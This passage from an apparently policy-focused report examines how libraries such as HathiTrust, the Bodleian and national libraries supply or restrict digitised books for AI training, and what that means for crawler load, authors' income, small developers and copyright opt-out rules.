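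Other libraries have made similar deals. Österreichische Nationalbibliothek (2026) explained its cooperation with Google after the Austrian authors' association raised questions. Since 2011 Google has scanned 753,000 out-of-copyright works there, also on non-exclusive terms. These make up about a fifth of everything the library has digitised. When OpenAI approached the Boston Public Library, the library made clear that anything it digitised would be for everyone, as The Star's *AI chatbots need more books* (2025) reports.

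### HathiTrust's noncommercial programme

HathiTrust, the digital library that holds scans for more than 200 member libraries, has chosen to serve researchers and the public but not companies. *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books* (Vautour, 2026) reproduces the announcement of HathiTrust's programme, Transparent Books. The Mellon Foundation is giving $5 million over five years to HathiTrust and two partners, Northeastern University's library and Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports authors who want their work to benefit the public.

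The partners will use AI to improve catalogue records and scanned text, and build a search tool for readers. They will also supply text and page images in bulk to academic and other noncommercial users, who may mine them or build specialised language models. The plan includes books still in copyright, and the partners want researchers to have lawful access to them without going through a company.

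The idea came from a 2024 essay in which Dan Cohen, who runs Northeastern's library, and Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance called books "Big AI's Achilles' heel". Cohen (2026) recalls in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* that the essay led to a planning grant and workshops. HathiTrust emerged from these as the best base for the work because it already had the scans and computing systems.

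HathiTrust's 19 million volumes would contain about 4.7 trillion tokens if they are as long on average as Harvard's. That is about a seventh of DeepSeek's corpus, and much of it is recent enough to compete with what companies buy. HathiTrust is the only collection large enough to affect commercial developers' decisions, but its terms exclude them. Admitting them would probably bring lawsuits over the books still in copyright.

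The grant comes to about 26 cents a volume, so most of the work must rely on existing scans. If researchers train a model on the books and release its weights under a permissive licence, a company could still benefit from the books without receiving them.

### Blocked crawlers and overloaded sites

Some libraries have tried to make scraping harder instead of offering an alternative. In 2024 the Dutch national library blocked AI companies' crawlers from its public online collections, such as Delpher, which holds millions of pages of old Dutch newspapers, books and magazines.

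In the model, a block raises c and p for anyone who ignores it. This effect is limited because crawlers can disregard robots.txt, and a newspaper from 1870 has no copyright owner who could opt out, so the library has to rely on its terms of use for such pages. Earlier copies also remain in ready-made crawls unless a developer removes them, as the Apertus team did.

Libraries also complain about the load on their websites. Michael Weinberg of the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with museums and libraries, published a survey of 43 heritage institutions in 2025. Thirty-nine had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those blamed AI bots. Some noticed the traffic only when it knocked their collections offline. Institutions with problems were probably more likely to answer, so the proportions may not hold for the whole sector. CENL likewise expects that bots have slowed down many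 national libraries' sites.

Developers do not consider the cost of serving their requests, because the library pays for the servers. A company that would not pay ten cents for a page may request it fifty times if each request is free.

Offering the same text as a single download may not do much to relieve a library's servers, even though the download should be an easy replacement for scraping. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has offered free bulk copies of its text for years. In April 2025 it reported that bandwidth for images and video had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, and that bots caused 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic but only about 35 per cent of page views. Much of that traffic was for images, which the text downloads don't include. Still, an operator whose crawler already visits every site has little reason to write special software for one that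 offers a download.

Libraries that want to change this probably need both to limit heavy crawlers on their websites and to make their datasets easy to find and use. The Bodleian's policy commits the library to openness but allows it to take "technical, contractual or other measures" against automated extraction.

### Whether free text subsidises large companies

Taxpayers and library donors cover part of a company's costs when it uses scans they paid for. Large companies gain most, because the same improvement is worth more in a product with a billion users than in one with ten thousand.

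Every company gets the same text, so none gains an advantage over a large rival. Some companies also contribute, as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did to Harvard's dataset. Using the public text saves these companies money, about $39 million in Harvard's case, but this is small compared with what they would spend anyway, so withholding the text would hardly slow them.

Public libraries and archives could instead charge developers for their collections. *AI systems could use Met Office and National Archives data* (Milmo, 2026) reported that British ministers planned to do this for some public collections. But a library can't charge more than its customer would pay to get the text elsewhere, which is nothing for a public domain book already online and perhaps $20 for one sold in second-hand shops.

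### Authors' income

The model suggests that free old books from libraries replace few purchases and do little to lower what companies pay authors for their text, because old books are poor substitutes for new ones. For example, a company that wants a medical textbook from 2024 will not accept one from 1904 instead.

Second-hand books are a bigger threat to licensing income. When a company buys a used copy and scans it, the author receives nothing, and in the United States Judge Alsup has approved the practice. As long as that ruling stands, a publisher charging $5,000 for a title competes with bookshops charging a few dollars. The publisher can still offer what bookshops can't, such as clean files, legal certainty in other countries and books that have not yet reached the second-hand market.

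Models built under a research exception could also reduce licensing income. If a national library trains on a country's recent books without payment and releases the weights, a company that wants its model to handle Swedish or Slovene better can build on the library's model, and has less reason to pay the authors. Swedish authors' organisations have grounds for concern, although the Swedish national library's current models don't write text. Norway's agreement has had the opposite effect. Newspapers receive money because a public library wanted their text, and before the agreement neither the library nor any company was paying them for this use on a comparable scale. Kopinor's members would gain more if the state financed the book agreement, but would lose a customer if the state decided that Google's models wrote good enough Norwegian.

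### Small developers and small languages

Public text has more influence on developers that start with little data and money. A new company has no stock of old crawls and purchased books, so each free source adds more to its model. It is also less able to survive a lawsuit: Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion to settle one, but a $15 million bill would close most start-ups.

Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) notes that researchers and entrepreneurs still struggle to get large numbers of books in digital form, despite the growth of e-books. Its main example of what filled the gap is Books3, a dataset of more than 170,000 books that plaintiffs cited in suits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Bloomberg. Buying a million used books at $20 each would cost $20 million, more than the €13.5 million the Dutch government gave the whole GPT-NL project.

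Small developers can use free library text instead of a pirated collection. Pleias and the Danish Foundation Models project work largely with open text, and both have produced models. Public supply made it practical for them to avoid unlicensed text, but it is harder to say that it changed their behaviour, because that was already their aim.

In small languages, the public collection may be most of the text that exists. Even so, a Norwegian hospital that uses Borealis instead of a commercial chatbot still depends on the text Google used to train Gemma, because Borealis is built on Gemma.

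### The Lisbon Council's argument for opt-outs

Biga wrote his policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, with money from Meta. He compares unlimited mining, an opt-out rule like the EU's, and an opt-in rule, under which developers need a licence for every work.

In his central scenario, unlimited mining adds €1.2 trillion to the EU's output by 2035. The opt-out rule, which lets creators refuse, reduces that gain by €258 billion to €942 billion. He therefore defends the present European rule against compulsory licensing, but does not recommend unlimited mining. He argues that an opt-in system would give so many owners a veto that much text would go unused, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. Companies would also face years of uncertainty while the law changed, and some would leave. He thinks copyright can protect creators when a model produces text that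 copies theirs.

The estimate depends on the assumption that an opt-in rule would substantially slow AI development. Europeans can use models trained elsewhere, so productivity need not fall in proportion to the training lost in Europe. Biga also warns that early fees could stop profitable products from emerging and so deprive creators of later income. This argument applies better to a start-up than to Meta.

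His point about transaction costs has more support. The libraries in Slovenia and Norway each needed about two years to reach an agreement, even though both countries are small and few parties were involved. But Norway's collective licence shows that an agreement does not have to give every owner a veto.

Broad mining rights would weaken the effect that public supply might have on scraping. They reduce pD towards zero, and a developer that pays almost nothing for scraped text will keep it however much a library offers. Stricter rules would have the opposite effect. Jensen proposed a presumption of use to the Council of Europe, which Biga counts among the barriers to mining. It would raise p for developers that conceal their sources, making a free library corpus worth more to them as a safe alternative. A government that wants cleaner provenance therefore has to consider its copyright rules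 and its digitisation budget together.

### What a library can ask for in return

A developer will accept a condition on a library's text if the text is worth more to it than what it must give up. A company would immediately refuse to give up its web crawl, because the crawl is worth far more than any library's books. Smaller requests are realistic, such as requiring a company to name the collection in its published training summary, return corrected text, or report catalogue errors. These conditions would be easy to meet for public domain material. Slovenia's library has already made a similar bargain with the GAMS team.

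The Bodleian had some leverage before it signed, since OpenAI wanted the partnership for more than the text. Most libraries have less, and a company that dislikes one library's conditions can often find the same old books at another. Common terms would help, and European libraries have begun to collect the information they would need to set them. CENL asked each national library for one coordinated survey response by 15 August 2026. The survey covers how each library creates, publishes and governs its text datasets and how these relate to commercial and non-commercial models, and the answers will feed into a white paper. Lu, Ridge and Moreux (2026), in *Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries*, released early results with a colleague from the German national library. A survey of libraries can show what they offer and on what terms, but finding out whether a company dropped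 another source as a result would take a survey of developers.
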